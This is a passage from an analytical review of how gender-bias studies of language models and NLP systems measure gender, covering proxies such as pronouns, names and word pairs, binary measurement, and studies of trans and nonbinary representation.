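| Photographs labelled by software | 3 | 0 | Software can read gender from a face |

### Pronouns and first names

A program that uses pronouns as a proxy for gender looks for words such as "he" and "she" and assigns a gender to whoever they refer to. Most studies count only those two, so they leave out people who use "they" or a newer pronoun such as "ze", and misclassify anyone whose pronoun doesn't match their gender in the expected way. Vig and colleagues (2020) and Yeo and Chen tried adding "they", but could not interpret the results in the same way as those for "he" and "she", partly because systems tend to treat "they" as plural.

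Gendered pronouns may also be missing. Gadhia and colleagues had a model write stories about workers of specified genders, and 15.9% of the stories were in the first person with no gendered pronouns. The team therefore used a classifier that also considered names and titles. Still, Devinney and colleagues rate pronouns among the better proxies for the gender of people described in English text, particularly if a study includes more than "he" and "she".

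Researchers who infer gender from first names look up each name in a list such as a census and assign the gender of the majority. If 60% of people called Miaoran are women, this method labels everyone with that name a woman and is wrong about 40% of them. The usual alternative is to discard uncertain names, which changes who is in the study. The link between a name and a gender also varies by place. *Andrea* is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. Many Chinese names also lose their gender association when written in the Latin alphabet.

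*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* distinguishes studying names from studying people through their names. It accepts research on what a model associates with the name "Madeleine" and on how people perceive someone with that name. It considers giving invented characters gendered names only marginally acceptable, because doing so reinforces the idea that names reveal gender. It rejects conclusions about real people drawn from their names alone.

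A single study can involve both people's own gender and the gender that others infer. Mohammad (2020) used first names to study who writes NLP papers and whom other researchers cite. A count of women authors depends on the authors' own gender, which a name may get wrong. For citations, the relevant gender may be the one a reader infers from the name, so the name is better evidence.

Unlike pronouns, names let researchers compare different groups of women, for example by choosing names associated with Black women and white women of the same generation. Devinney and colleagues recommend using many names for each group, because any one name also carries associations with age, race and religion.

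### Word lists and word pairs

A word list is a collection of supposedly masculine or feminine terms that a program counts in a text or locates in an embedding. Entries like "mother" and "king" are reasonable, but lists made by Zhao and colleagues, which several other teams reused, also contain terms such as "uterus", "penis" and "testosterone". In the sentence "He had surgery on his uterus", a program using such a list would find two masculine words and one feminine one, and could treat an accurate sentence about a trans man as a mixture of genders.

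Such lists can also influence what developers try to preserve. Kaneko and Bollegala wanted to keep "beard" associated with male nouns and "bikini" with female nouns because this would help a system recommend products. That might improve the average recommendation, but it could also lead an online shop to misgender customers. A word list is easier to defend when its entries refer to people of a stated gender rather than to body parts or clothes, and when the study makes claims about texts rather than about who wrote them.

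Word pairs match each masculine word with a feminine word that supposedly differs only in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten such pairs to find their gender direction, and other researchers swap the words in a pair to see whether a system's output changes. Devinney and colleagues give "bachelor" and "spinster" as a pair that fails. Both words refer to an unmarried person, but "spinster" is an insult. "Bachelor" also has a meaning that "spinster" lacks, so a word-for-word swap turns "she has a bachelor's degree" into "he has a spinster's degree".

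Suppose a program rates how pleasant words are on a scale from −1 to 1. It gives "bachelor" 0.1 and "spinster" −0.6, but "unmarried man" 0 and "unmarried woman" −0.1. The gap is 0.7 for the first pair and only 0.1 for the second. Most of the first gap therefore comes from "spinster" being an insult, which a program that understands English ought to recognise. Using that pair alone would overstate the program's bias against women. The lack of an equally insulting word for unmarried men may well reflect sexism in English, but that is a different finding from a program that rates unmarried women lower.

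When Lu and colleagues (2020) swapped gendered words, they left those referring to a proper noun unchanged, because changing the title in "Queen Elizabeth" would make the sentence "semantically incorrect". This is true of the late British monarch, but a character called Elizabeth becomes a king in the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films. Devinney and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish between words about a specific person, an unknown person and a group.

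Word pairs are most defensible when the researcher has checked that the two words match in tone and in meanings other than gender, and claims only to compare women with men. No choice of pairs can show how a system treats nonbinary people, because each pair contains only a word for women and a word for men.

### Photographs and annotators' labels

Researchers who study social media sometimes assign gender from users' profile photographs, using either human judges or facial-recognition software. Both methods usually offer two labels and treat the body as the source of gender, so they misgender nonbinary people and many trans people. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial facial-recognition systems were less accurate for people of colour, particularly dark-skinned women. Many profile pictures also don't show the account holder.

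A human judgement of someone's gender from a photograph is good evidence of how a viewer perceives them, which may be what a study of discrimination needs, but weak evidence of their own gender.

Some papers use gender labels that annotators assign after reading a text. Larson describes a study by Herring and Paolillo (2006), who determined the gender of blog authors from names, nicknames, explicit statements and "gender-indexical language". They did not publish the annotators' instructions or a measure of agreement between annotators, so nobody else could repeat the labelling.

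Labelling can also become circular. Rao and colleagues (2010) found Twitter users through sources such as fraternities, sororities, and men's and women's hygiene products, labelled them accordingly, and trained a program to predict the labels from tweets. The sample favoured users who fitted a conventional picture of men or women, so a program could do well on it and badly on everyone else. In 2014, Bamman and colleagues warned that an analysis that assumes two gender categories is "incapable of revealing violations of this assumption".

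Labels from annotators are also a poor check on other proxies. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* notes that some tests of name-based tools compare the tool's output with an annotator's judgement instead of the person's self-reported gender, so they show only whether two guesses agree. Annotation is more defensible if the text states the person's gender, or if the researchers publish their instructions to annotators and report the result as perceived gender.

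### Why binary measurement persists

About a fifth of the papers in the 2020 round, and a third in the 2021 round, acknowledged that gender is not binary but measured it as if it were. The acknowledgement was usually a sentence or two in a footnote or limitations section. Ghosh and Wilson's later review suggests that the practice continued.

Researchers who treat gender as binary often attribute the choice to their data. Dayanık and Padó (2021) assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that readers should not take this as a rejection of nonbinary gender. Luo and Glass (2023), whom Ghosh and Wilson quote, cited "the limitation of the existing benchmarks". Chang and McKeown (2019) were more specific, saying they could not find enough examples of pronouns such as "ze" in their texts.

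Others cite common practice. One team in the survey wrote that "we follow the literature and address only binary gender". These reasons reinforce each other, because a team that builds a new dataset with two labels to match older ones gives the next team another reason to use two.

Devinney and colleagues call Dayanık and Padó's choice a "clear rejection" of nonbinary people, whatever its motive. That is too strong a description of what the researchers believed, since someone can regret a gap in the data and still have to work with it. But it describes the result more fairly, because a system tested only on women and men could fail nonbinary people completely without anyone noticing.

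A study that considers only two genders can address this limitation in more than a footnote. Devinney and colleagues praise Falenska and Çetinoğlu (2021), who studied the titles of Wikipedia articles, for explaining exactly why they considered only two genders and returning to the question throughout. By contrast, Sun and colleagues (2019) recommended that future work consider nonbinary genders but defined gender bias as a preference for "one gender over the other", which allows for only two.

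The language under study can also make it harder to include nonbinary people. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, uses what it calls a "binary lens" and points out that German makes it particularly hard to refer to nonbinary people. The ethics statement in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) concedes that a strictly binary treatment oversimplifies identity and leaves the problem to future work, but it gives no such linguistic reason.

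### Three examples from 2026

Gadhia and colleagues used two genders to match the US labour statistics, which is a sound reason when comparing results with those statistics. They noted that their method can't show how OLMo 3 portrays nonbinary workers.

It is less convincing for the finding that each later stage of training raised the odds of a female character, because that calculation compares versions of the model with each other and doesn't use the labour statistics. The classifier could label a character "male", "female" or "none", and the team left the "none" stories out of the odds calculation. Including them would have shown whether training also changed how often the model gave a character no gender.

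Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, asked six models to rate an imaginary job candidate on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They told the models only that the candidate had been successful and was male or female. They then compared the gap between the models' ratings of women and men with the gap between women's and men's self-descriptions in published data from 48 countries. When prompted in Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 rated women as more emotional than men by 2.04 standard deviations, while the gap in Koreans' self-descriptions was 0.41.

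Choi and colleagues say that the questionnaire forced them to use a binary marker. This is true of the comparison with people, since the published data give differences between women and men. But they could also have asked the models to rate a nonbinary candidate on the same items and compared the result with the models' ratings of women and men, even though there was no human figure for a nonbinary candidate.

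Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, define gender as the social category that a model assigns to an imagined writer, and distinguish it from biological sex. They showed ten models phrases in the style of a young child, such as one about a favourite doll, and asked for the writer's name, age and gender, accepting "nonbinary" as an answer.

The difficulty arises when they turn the answers into numbers. They count a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a nonbinary child as 0.5, then measure how far the answers are on average from the stereotype:

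distance = average of |stereotypical answer − model's answer|

For the doll, the stereotypical answer is "girl", coded as 1. A model that answers "nonbinary" all ten times has a distance of 0.5, the same as a model that answers "girl" five times and "boy" five times. How much this affects the results depends on how often the models answered "nonbinary", which readers can check in the data the team published for each phrase.

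### Bias on a single scale

Calado (2025) argues in *Some Myths About Bias* that binary thinking affects more than the number of genders in a study. Calado uses queer studies, which examines how categories of gender and sexuality sustain power, to identify two mistaken assumptions in methods based on word embeddings.

One assumption in gender-bias papers is that bias is either present or absent. The Word Embedding Association Test reduces the different problems a group may face, such as insults, stereotypes or a lack of attention, to one score. For example, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) found that names which appeared less often in training text had more negative associations. A poor score for a minority group's names could therefore reflect their rarity, hostile text about the group, or both. Adding more text that mentions the names might help with rarity but not with hostility.

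The other assumption is that genders are symmetrical opposites, and that equalising their scores therefore makes a system fair. Calado's example is again "bachelor" and "spinster". Butler and other scholars in queer studies argue that a pair of opposites hides both the unequal power between its members and whatever the pair leaves out. Equalising "he" and "she" in an embedding doesn't raise the low status of "spinster" or help people whom neither pronoun fits.

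The argument about symmetry is the stronger of the two. The effect size in the Word Embedding Association Test can be small or large and point in either direction, so the test does not give a yes-or-no answer. A better version of Calado's complaint is that the test has only one dimension. Bolzoni and Capraro's scale has the same problem, because it includes nonbinary answers but places them halfway between girls and boys.

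Calado also questions whether all stereotypes need removing. "Delicate" can suggest subtlety or weakness, and Calado sees its association with women as harmful when people use it to demean or restrict them. Calado favours mixing associations over deleting them, for example by adding "the pretty doctor" to training data so that a translation system is more likely to translate the doctor as a woman. But this relies on the stereotype that prettiness is feminine, and Calado does not test whether it does more good than harm. The paper also leaves nonbinary identities to later work.

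### What researchers should report

Years before either survey appeared, Larson proposed four guidelines for studies that use gender as a variable:

1. Make the theory of gender explicit.
2. Avoid using gender unless the research question requires it.
3. Explain how the study assigned people to categories.
4. Respect the people involved, including the difficulty some have in answering a question about gender.

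Larson does not recommend a particular theory, and allows that the folk model may suit a study of how people talk about their own gender. A researcher can state a theory briefly, by quoting a definition from earlier work or saying what "gender" measures in the study. A reviewer objected that the second guideline might discourage people from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that such checks comply with the guideline because gender is necessary for them.

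Larson's own 2016 study shows what the guidelines can and can't achieve. Participants described their gender in an open text box and gave eight different labels. Larson grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as "Gender F", formed a similar "Gender M", and reported which answers went into each. The study still ended up with two gender categories, but readers could see how they were formed and criticise the method.

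Devinney and colleagues extend the first guideline to all research on gender bias. They also recommend that researchers decide which harm they hope to prevent before choosing a measure, and that they claim success only on the measures they tested. A team that closes the gap on one embedding test, for example, should not claim to have eliminated gender bias.

They also recommend working with the people a study affects, especially when collecting more data about a small group. More data can make a system work better for trans people, but it can also put them in danger. The team advises researchers to consider how their own backgrounds affect what they notice, but does not ask them to publish this, since doing so could put some of them at risk.

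Devinney and colleagues' recommendation on vocabulary is more contentious. They want researchers to use "masculine" and "feminine" for words and "men", "women" and "nonbinary people" for people, and to avoid "male" and "female" for both. Separate terms for words and people would help under any theory, because they prevent confusion between linguistic and social gender. But a researcher who accepts Byrne's sex-based account would consider "female" the accurate term for the group they are studying.

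### How the coders' own theory affected the results

Devinney and colleagues say that Butler's theory of performativity guided their survey. They describe themselves as white academics based in Sweden, and the first author as a queer, gender non-conforming person who is more likely to notice when research assumes that nobody is trans. These disclosures help readers judge the coding, but the survey gives no rate of agreement between coders.

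Of the survey's findings, the binary count depends least on its theory of gender. Someone who believes that there are only two genders could read the same papers and find that almost all considered only men and women, but would not see this as a fault. Other reviews also support the count. In Ghosh and Wilson's review, 91% of papers treated gender as binary, close to the survey's 90%, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, which reviews 304 papers, reports that most treat gender as binary.

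The survey's interpretation of that count is more open to dispute. Devinney and colleagues say that the binary papers reflect the folk model, which also holds that gender is physical and unchangeable. But a study can treat gender as binary without sharing those assumptions. For example, a study that counted everyone who described themselves as a woman or a man would include many trans people. Devinney and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but report that few papers took this approach.

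The essentialist and inclusive codes depend most on the coders' own theory of gender. A researcher who quoted Byrne's definition and grouped people by recorded sex would have met Larson's demand for an explicit theory, but the survey's coders would probably have labeled the paper essentialist.

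## Measurements that start from a theory of gender

Most of the teams that Devinney and colleagues surveyed chose a measure first and left readers to infer the theory of gender behind it. A few teams have instead started with a claim about what gender is, worked out what a system could get wrong if that claim is true, and built a test for that failure.

### Removing gender cues one at a time

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) starts from the difference between social gender and the ways English marks gender. Someone deciding whom "she" refers to might rely on a name, a title, a word such as "sister" or a stereotype. An experimenter can remove these cues separately to find out which ones matter.

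They applied up to four changes to Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two named people. They replaced "he" and "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze", swapped names for an initial and a random surname, replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, and deleted titles. In one passage, Mrs. Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, becomes M. Booth, the younger sibling of T. Schneider. Crowd workers then chose which person the pronoun referred to.

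The workers' accuracy fell significantly when the pronouns were gender-neutral, and names were the next most important cue. Removing gendered nouns or titles made no significant difference, but only 3% of the passages contained a title, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of titles. Five coreference systems were less accurate than the workers but showed much the same pattern.

Cao and Daumé conclude that stereotypes about social gender matter most in these judgements. Their results support a weaker claim, because "they" can be plural and many readers have never seen "ze". Some workers may have struggled with these pronouns for those reasons rather than because of the loss of gender information.

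### Texts by and about trans people

Cao and Daumé also tested the systems on unaltered text. They collected 95 documents by and about trans people: Wikipedia articles on people with nonbinary identities, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with the writers' permission. Forms of "he" made up 27% of the pronouns in these documents, forms of "she" 20%, forms of "they" 35%, and neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze") 18%. Some of the people described change their name or pronouns partway through a document.

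The best of the five systems had an F1 score of 34.3. Stanford's neural system scored 34.2, compared with about 60 on a standard benchmark. Some of that drop may be due to genre, since fan fiction differs from standard benchmark text in more than its pronouns.

A second result avoids this problem because it compares pronouns within the same documents. Cao and Daumé counted how often each system recognised that a pronoun referred to something, even if it chose the wrong person. Every system recognised at least 95% of the forms of "he" and "she". The average was around 90% for "they" and 13% for neopronouns, and two systems never recognised a neopronoun. If a search engine used such a system to rank pages by how often they mention someone, it could miss pages about a person who uses "xe".

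All five systems date from 2017 or earlier, so the figures describe the technology of that time. But they show a failure that WinoBias could not detect, because its sentences use only "he" and "she".

### Harms that nonbinary people described

Cao and Daumé derived possible harms from existing classifications. For *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) instead asked people who might experience such harms about them. They defined gender as gender identity, meaning how individuals experience their own gender, so nonbinary people were the obvious source of evidence.

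Nineteen nonbinary people who knew something about AI tried out three language tools: one that picked out names in a text, one that resolved coreference and one that translated. They then answered questions about whether the tools could cause harm, which included no examples. For each tool, more than 84% of them could think of a bad outcome for nonbinary people, and they considered translation the most serious case.

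In one of their examples, software that scans CVs might discard a nonbinary person's application because it doesn't recognise the name. Some nonbinary people choose names that are also ordinary nouns or single letters. In another example, a system given "Alice Smith plays for the soccer team. They scored the most goals" might link "they" to the team instead of Alice. In a third, an insurer's software might reject a claim because the diagnosis seemed not to match the patient's pronouns.

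The survey had 19 respondents, so each accounts for more than five percentage points. All but two were white, and none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions. The survey is good for finding possible harms but can't show how often they occur.

The team then looked for causes in the data. In 4.5 billion words and symbols of English Wikipedia, "he" appeared more than 15 million times, "she" 4.8 million times and "xe" about 4,500 times. Most of the uses of "xe" were the name of an organisation called Xe, and "ze" was mostly a Polish word. In a GloVe embedding computed from this text, the nearest neighbours of "she" include "her" and "woman", while those of "xe" include "gtx" and "py".

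Finally, the team tested whether BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in blanks, would keep using a pronoun it had just been given. A typical test was the sentence "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment", followed by a second sentence with a blank for the next pronoun. The team repeated the test with 919 first names that had little association with either women or men.

| Pronoun given | Correct next pronoun | Share of tests in which BERT chose it |
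|---|---|---|
| his | he | 86.1% |
| her | she | 78.5% |
| their | they | 52.1% |
| xir | xe | 0% |
| zir | ze | 0% |

The zeros are less informative than they look, because "xe" and "ze" are not in BERT's fixed vocabulary. The result for "they" may also overstate the problem. The template printed in the paper has "was" after the blank, which is ungrammatical with "they" in standard English, so a fair test would have allowed "were".

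In 2023 Anaelia Ovalle, one of Dev's co-authors, led *"I'm fully who I am"*, a study that started from trans and nonbinary people's perspectives to measure bias in text that models generate freely.

### Three requirements drawn from Butler

Hafner and colleagues made the most direct attempt to turn a theory of gender into a measurement. They take from Butler the idea that language creates an "imaginable domain", so that people find a gender harder to imagine, or to accept as normal, if their language has no words for it. From this they derive three requirements for a language model:

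1. It should not treat gender as determined by sex characteristics.
2. It should have a meaningful representation of every gender term, including words such as "nonbinary".
3. It should not associate any gender term with harmful stereotypes.

To test the first two, the team gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". The openings used ten sex characteristics in five pairs: male and female, penis and vagina, prostate and uterus, testosterone and estrogen, XY and XX chromosomes. If a model splits a word into several pieces, the word's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities.

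The team tested 16 models: four versions each of GPT-2, T5 and Llama, and two each of RoBERTa and Mistral. They range from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download them, which makes the experiment easy to repeat. But they are much older than today's leading systems, and even the newest was trained on text that ends around 2023.

One of the team's measures uses the log ratio from the dialect experiments to compare the same continuation after the two members of a pair:

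ratio = log P(term after the female characteristic) − log P(term after the male characteristic)

The ratio is negative if the male characteristic makes the term more probable, positive if the female one does, and zero if there is no difference. Most ratios were negative for "a man" and tended to be positive for "a woman". Both patterns were more consistent in larger models. The other five terms showed no clear pattern.

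The raw probabilities are consistent with this. In the largest model of each family, the most probable of the seven terms was always "a man" or "a woman". For the largest Llama and Mistral models, it matched the folk model of gender in all ten contexts, and for the other three it did so in most of them.

The test doesn't fit its theory perfectly. Butler doubts that sex is a natural pair of categories, but the prompts divide sex characteristics into two matching lists. They also pair the prostate with the uterus, which is not its anatomical counterpart. The experiment can therefore show that a model links sex to gender, but it provides little evidence about how the model represents intersex people.

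### Model size and a puzzling formula

The team's best-known result is that larger models link sex and gender more strongly. To show this, it gave each model a single score. The seven terms and ten contexts make 70 combinations. Ten of them fit the folk model: "a man" after each of the five male characteristics and "a woman" after each of the five female ones. The other 60 do not. The printed formula is:

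score = (sum of log P over the 10 folk combinations − sum of log P over the other 60) ÷ 7

Hafner and colleagues report scores from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral, the larger Mistral model. The rank correlation between size and score is 0.89, where 1 would mean every larger model scored higher than every smaller one. All 16 scores are positive, and Hafner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that even small models have learned the folk model.

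But under the printed formula, a model that makes no connection between sex and gender can score far from zero. Suppose a model gave every term a probability of one in a million in every context. Each natural logarithm would be about −13.8. Because the formula subtracts 60 of these logarithms and adds only ten, the score would be 50 × 13.8 ÷ 7, or about 99. Halving every probability would also raise a model's score by about 5 points, although its preferences among the terms would stay the same.

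The published scores can't have come from this formula either. Many of the probabilities in the paper's charts are far below one in a million, which would put the scores in the hundreds. A caption also gives the number of gender terms as six, while the text lists seven. The team probably calculated something else, such as a difference between averages, but the paper doesn't link to any code that would confirm this. Until the calculation is known, the positive scores do not show that all 16 models have learned the folk model. The ratios for matched pairs are better evidence, because their zero point is clear.

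The trend with size is plausible, since the matched pairs show a similar trend and the largest model in every family scored higher than the smallest. It is uncertain how much of the trend is due to size, because the larger models are mostly newer and were trained on different text, and models from the same family are not independent cases.

### Less probable than a windscreen

A low probability for "genderfluid" could just mean that the word is rare. To test whether models treat such terms as descriptions of people at all, the team compared them with 47 random nouns unrelated to people, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". It calculated the probability of each noun after each opening and used the median as a baseline.

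In the largest T5 model, all five terms other than "a man" and "a woman" were consistently less probable than this baseline. In Mixtral, the same was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". The result is more striking because "The person who has testosterone is windscreen" is ungrammatical, whereas the same sentence ending in "genderfluid" is grammatical.

The comparison doesn't fully separate a failure to capture a term's meaning from the effect of its rarity, because a model can capture what a word means and still give it a very low probability. A further test could put the terms in contexts where they fit, such as a sentence about someone who identifies as neither a man nor a woman. If the nouns still scored higher, the model would clearly be failing to capture the terms' meaning.

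### Gender and illness

For the third requirement, the team tested whether models associate gender terms with illness, because diagnostic manuals in the 20th century classified gender variance as a disorder. It gave the models openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and measured the probability of 40 mental and 70 physical conditions. It then compared each probability with the one after "The person who is a man has", again as a log ratio.

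Hafner and colleagues report that models consistently associated the trans and nonbinary terms more strongly with mental illnesses than with physical ones. In GPT-2, for example, "transgender" raised the probability of "post-traumatic stress" more than that of any other condition and lowered the probability of "coronavirus".

The word "consistently" is too strong for the detailed results. For the largest model of each family, Hafner and colleagues chart whether associations with mental and physical illnesses differ significantly for each of six terms, including "a woman". The difference is significant for all six terms in RoBERTa and GPT-2, five in Mixtral, three in T5 and only two in Llama. In T5, the three conditions most strongly associated with "transgender" were lung disease, diabetes and viral skin infections, all of them physical. Llama is the largest of the 16 models, so the pattern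 does not simply get stronger with size.

"Body dysmorphia" appeared among the three most strongly associated conditions eight times. It is a disorder in which people fixate on supposed flaws in their appearance. Its name resembles "gender dysphoria", a diagnosis many trans people receive, which was not on the team's list. Some of these results may therefore come from the models confusing the two terms. That confusion would still be a mistake in a doctor's software, but a different one from treating trans people as generally mentally ill.

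The team used one sentence pattern for sex characteristics and one for illnesses. It argues that even small differences are meaningful because a model returns the same probabilities every time. But repeating the same prompt can't show whether the result depends on its wording. In the Amazon team's experiment on predicting and making choices, removing one word could change a model's average considerably, so testing several phrasings would probably have been safer.

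### Pronouns in rewritten text

Two studies from 2026 test models in situations closer to everyday use. In the first, *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) at Apple had models rewrite short texts. They start from the idea that a person's gender identity determines which words fit them, so a model rewriting a text should not add a gender that the text leaves unspecified.

A hundred English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote the 640 texts, which average 66 words. Each text centres on one person, identified by a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs." or a family word such as "husband". The writers used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. The team counted two kinds of failure: "gendering", when a model adds a gendered pronoun that wasn't in the text, and "misgendering", when it changes a gendered word to a different gender. Using no pronoun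 or a neutral one was always acceptable.

The team asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models, to rewrite each text as journalism and to make it funnier. When the original used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added "he" or "she", usually the one that fit the stereotype. For people with no stereotyped gender, such as a "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she".

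In one original text, Mrs. Thompson has made all the plans and "they" will handle any problems. GPT-4o rewrote this so that "she" has managed all the details, but left "they" unchanged inside a quotation. In another, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o turned Eli into a woman waiting for "her husband". The models also sometimes made a gendered text neutral, for instance by changing a male florist's "his" to "they". The team saw this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job or when the job had no gender stereotype.

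The counting rule is stricter than ordinary usage. If a text mentions "Mrs. Jackson" without a pronoun, most readers would consider "she" a reasonable guess, but the rule counts it as gendering. The rates were highest for titles and family words, where such guesses are most natural, so a high total partly reflects normal English. The Mrs. Thompson example is a clearer failure because the original text already contained a pronoun.

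Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have reduced the errors that existing benchmarks measure, such as mistakes about occupations, without solving the wider problem. That would explain why occupations had the lowest rates, though the experiment can't confirm it. The team left out neopronouns because none of its writers used them. Eight LGBTQ people who often use neopronouns read the texts and confirmed that others could add neopronouns by replacing "they".

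### How people perceive a model's gender

In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) use Butler's theory, as Hafner and colleagues did, but they test people's perceptions instead of word probabilities. If gender is something people do through repeated acts, a model's writing style can come across as masculine or feminine even though the model has no gender to express. They therefore did not ask whether participants guessed correctly, since on this view there is no right answer.

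In October 2026, 1,060 adults in the United States each had five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, knowing they were talking to an AI. Before each chat, the researchers instructed the model to behave at one of seven levels, from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). Participants then rated the model on the same scale.

The average ratings rose with the instructions but stayed closer to the middle of the scale. Any such scale would partly produce this effect, because participants who misjudge a model set to 0 can only rate it too high, while those rating a model set to the middle can err in both directions. Models told to be "neither masculine nor feminine" received an average rating of 2.73 instead of 3, which is slightly masculine. The team cautions that this isn't how the models come across without instructions, because the prompt itself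 mentioned masculinity and femininity.

Participants relied on tone, word choice and subject matter. "Feminine" models wrote longer messages and used words such as "sweetie", which some people found warm and others annoying. One participant rated a model set to "very feminine" as slightly masculine because it could discuss mixed martial arts, like "my husband or brother". Another took football as a sign of masculinity, then remembered that she, a woman, had watched a game the day before.

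Women rated the models in the middle of the scale as slightly more masculine than men did. At the exact midpoint, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the team made several such comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

### What a test with two genders would have missed

Some of these findings depend on having more than two categories. If Cao and Daumé had looked only at "he" and "she", they would have reported that coreference systems find at least 95% of pronouns. With the same restriction, Kotek and colleagues would have reported an error rate under 5% for their two models.

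Hafner and colleagues say that a binary audit might not have found the link to mental illness. This is true of Mixtral, which associated the trans and nonbinary terms, but not "a woman", with mental illnesses more than physical ones. The point applies less well to GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which also showed the pattern for women.

By contrast, any researcher could measure the link between testosterone and "a man" using two genders. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found a similar link between "she" and ovarian cancer, and they chose to keep it. In this case, the theory gave researchers a reason to regard the association as a problem, but they did not need the theory to detect it.

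Much of this work didn't require Butler's theory in particular. A researcher can discover that a system can't process "xe" just by including the word in a test, and even someone who thinks sex determines gender could agree that a program should understand sentences people write. Performativity was more useful for suggesting what to investigate. It led one team from the history of diagnosis to a list of illnesses, and another to study readers as well as models.

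Fadaei and colleagues still used a scale that runs from masculine to feminine, which can represent a nonbinary style only as a point in the middle. One participant noticed this and qualified an answer as applying only if they were "ignoring Nonbinary". The same difficulty arose when Bolzoni and Capraro coded a nonbinary child as 0.5.

### Whether an accurate association can be harmful

A sceptic could say that Hafner and colleagues have mostly shown that models are accurate, since most people with a prostate are men and a model trained to predict text should reflect that. If 99 of every 100 people whom writers describe as having a prostate are men, a model that gives "a man" 99% of the probability is correct about the text but still fails the first requirement. As with the stories about nurses, whether the model counts as biased depends on whether the baseline is accuracy or something else.

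Hafner (2025), in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, replies that the facts are more complicated, because a woman with polycystic ovary syndrome, a trans woman and an intersex person may all have raised testosterone without being men. But a model that gives "a man" a probability of 99% already allows for such exceptions. To show that the models are inaccurate, the team would have had to compare the models' probabilities with real proportions, which it did not do.

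Other results are hard to defend as accurate, such as rating a person with a uterus as no more likely to be genderfluid than to be a windscreen. In Llama, "iron deficiency" was among the three conditions least associated with "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer" and "genderfluid", and it was less probable after each of them than after "a man". Iron deficiency is more common in people who menstruate, including many trans men and nonbinary people, so the real association is probably the reverse.

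The sceptic may be partly right about mental illness. If trans people are diagnosed with depression more often than other people, some of the association reflects reality. Hafner and colleagues say comparing their results with medical knowledge was beyond the scope of the study, so they can't show how much of the association is false.

An accurate association can still cause harm, depending on how it is used. The team worries about "diagnostic overshadowing", in which a clinician mistakes a physical illness for a mental one. Suppose anxiety causes the chest pain of 60 out of 100 nonbinary patients. A program that always suggests anxiety would be right about those 60 but would delay treatment for the other 40. The sensible remedy is to make the program check each patient for physical causes, which does not require giving it inaccurate averages.

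### From short prompts to real use

People don't normally ask a medical chatbot to complete "The person who is genderfluid has". The associations might disappear when the prompt includes a full description of a patient, or might never affect the model's advice. The earlier finding that common bias metrics often fail to predict who receives a resource is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions about medical advice from these prompts.

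Hafner argues that developers have taught chatbots to avoid openly sexist answers without changing the underlying concept of gender. The experiment could not test this, because its 16 models were pre-trained versions, not the chat products that companies build from them. The best support for her argument comes from the research on dialect, which found that training with human feedback improved what models wrote about African Americans but hardly changed their associations with African-American English.

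Short prompts are useful for screening because they take little effort to run, cover 110 conditions at once, and help researchers decide where to look. The next step would be to give current chat models descriptions of symptoms that differ only in the patient's stated gender, and count how often each model suggests a mental cause. None of these studies did that, so the medical harm remains a hypothesis.

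*ProText* and the perception study are less open to this objection because they test tasks people give to chatbots. But they measure pronouns and impressions, neither of which is evidence about medical advice.

### Small groups and sparse data

Of the 1,060 participants in the perception study, 15 were nonbinary, three were genderfluid and one was agender. Fadaei and colleagues thought it irresponsible to chart these participants' answers beside those of more than a thousand women and men, so they quoted comments from the 19 instead. At the same rate, a study would need more than 11,000 participants to include 200 people from these groups, so recruiting them directly would be much cheaper.

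Sparse data can also mislead researchers about models. Dev and colleagues found that words for trans and nonbinary people were closer to unpleasant words in a GloVe embedding, with a score of 0.916 on the Word Embedding Association Test. As with minority groups' names, some of this association may reflect the words' rarity rather than hostile text. Comparing these words with equally rare words for other groups would help separate the two explanations.

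Researchers can partly make up for missing text by writing new text or altering existing text, as Cao and Daumé and the Apple team did, or by collecting it from specialised sources. Dev and colleagues used a wiki about nonbinary people, but found that it consisted mainly of short biographies and was dominated by Western cultures. They also warn against combining everyone who is neither a man nor a woman into one third category. This would give researchers larger samples, but could hide the difference between a system that handles only "they" well and one that also handles "xe".

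### When being counted exposes people

More data about a small group can put its members at risk. One of Dev's respondents feared that models which link information about a person across contexts could "out" trans and nonbinary people or "deadname" them (use a name they have given up). Many nonbinary people use one set of pronouns at work and another elsewhere, so a file that combines the two could reveal something they have chosen not to tell their employer. Some respondents also feared that people could use language models to enforce discriminatory policies.

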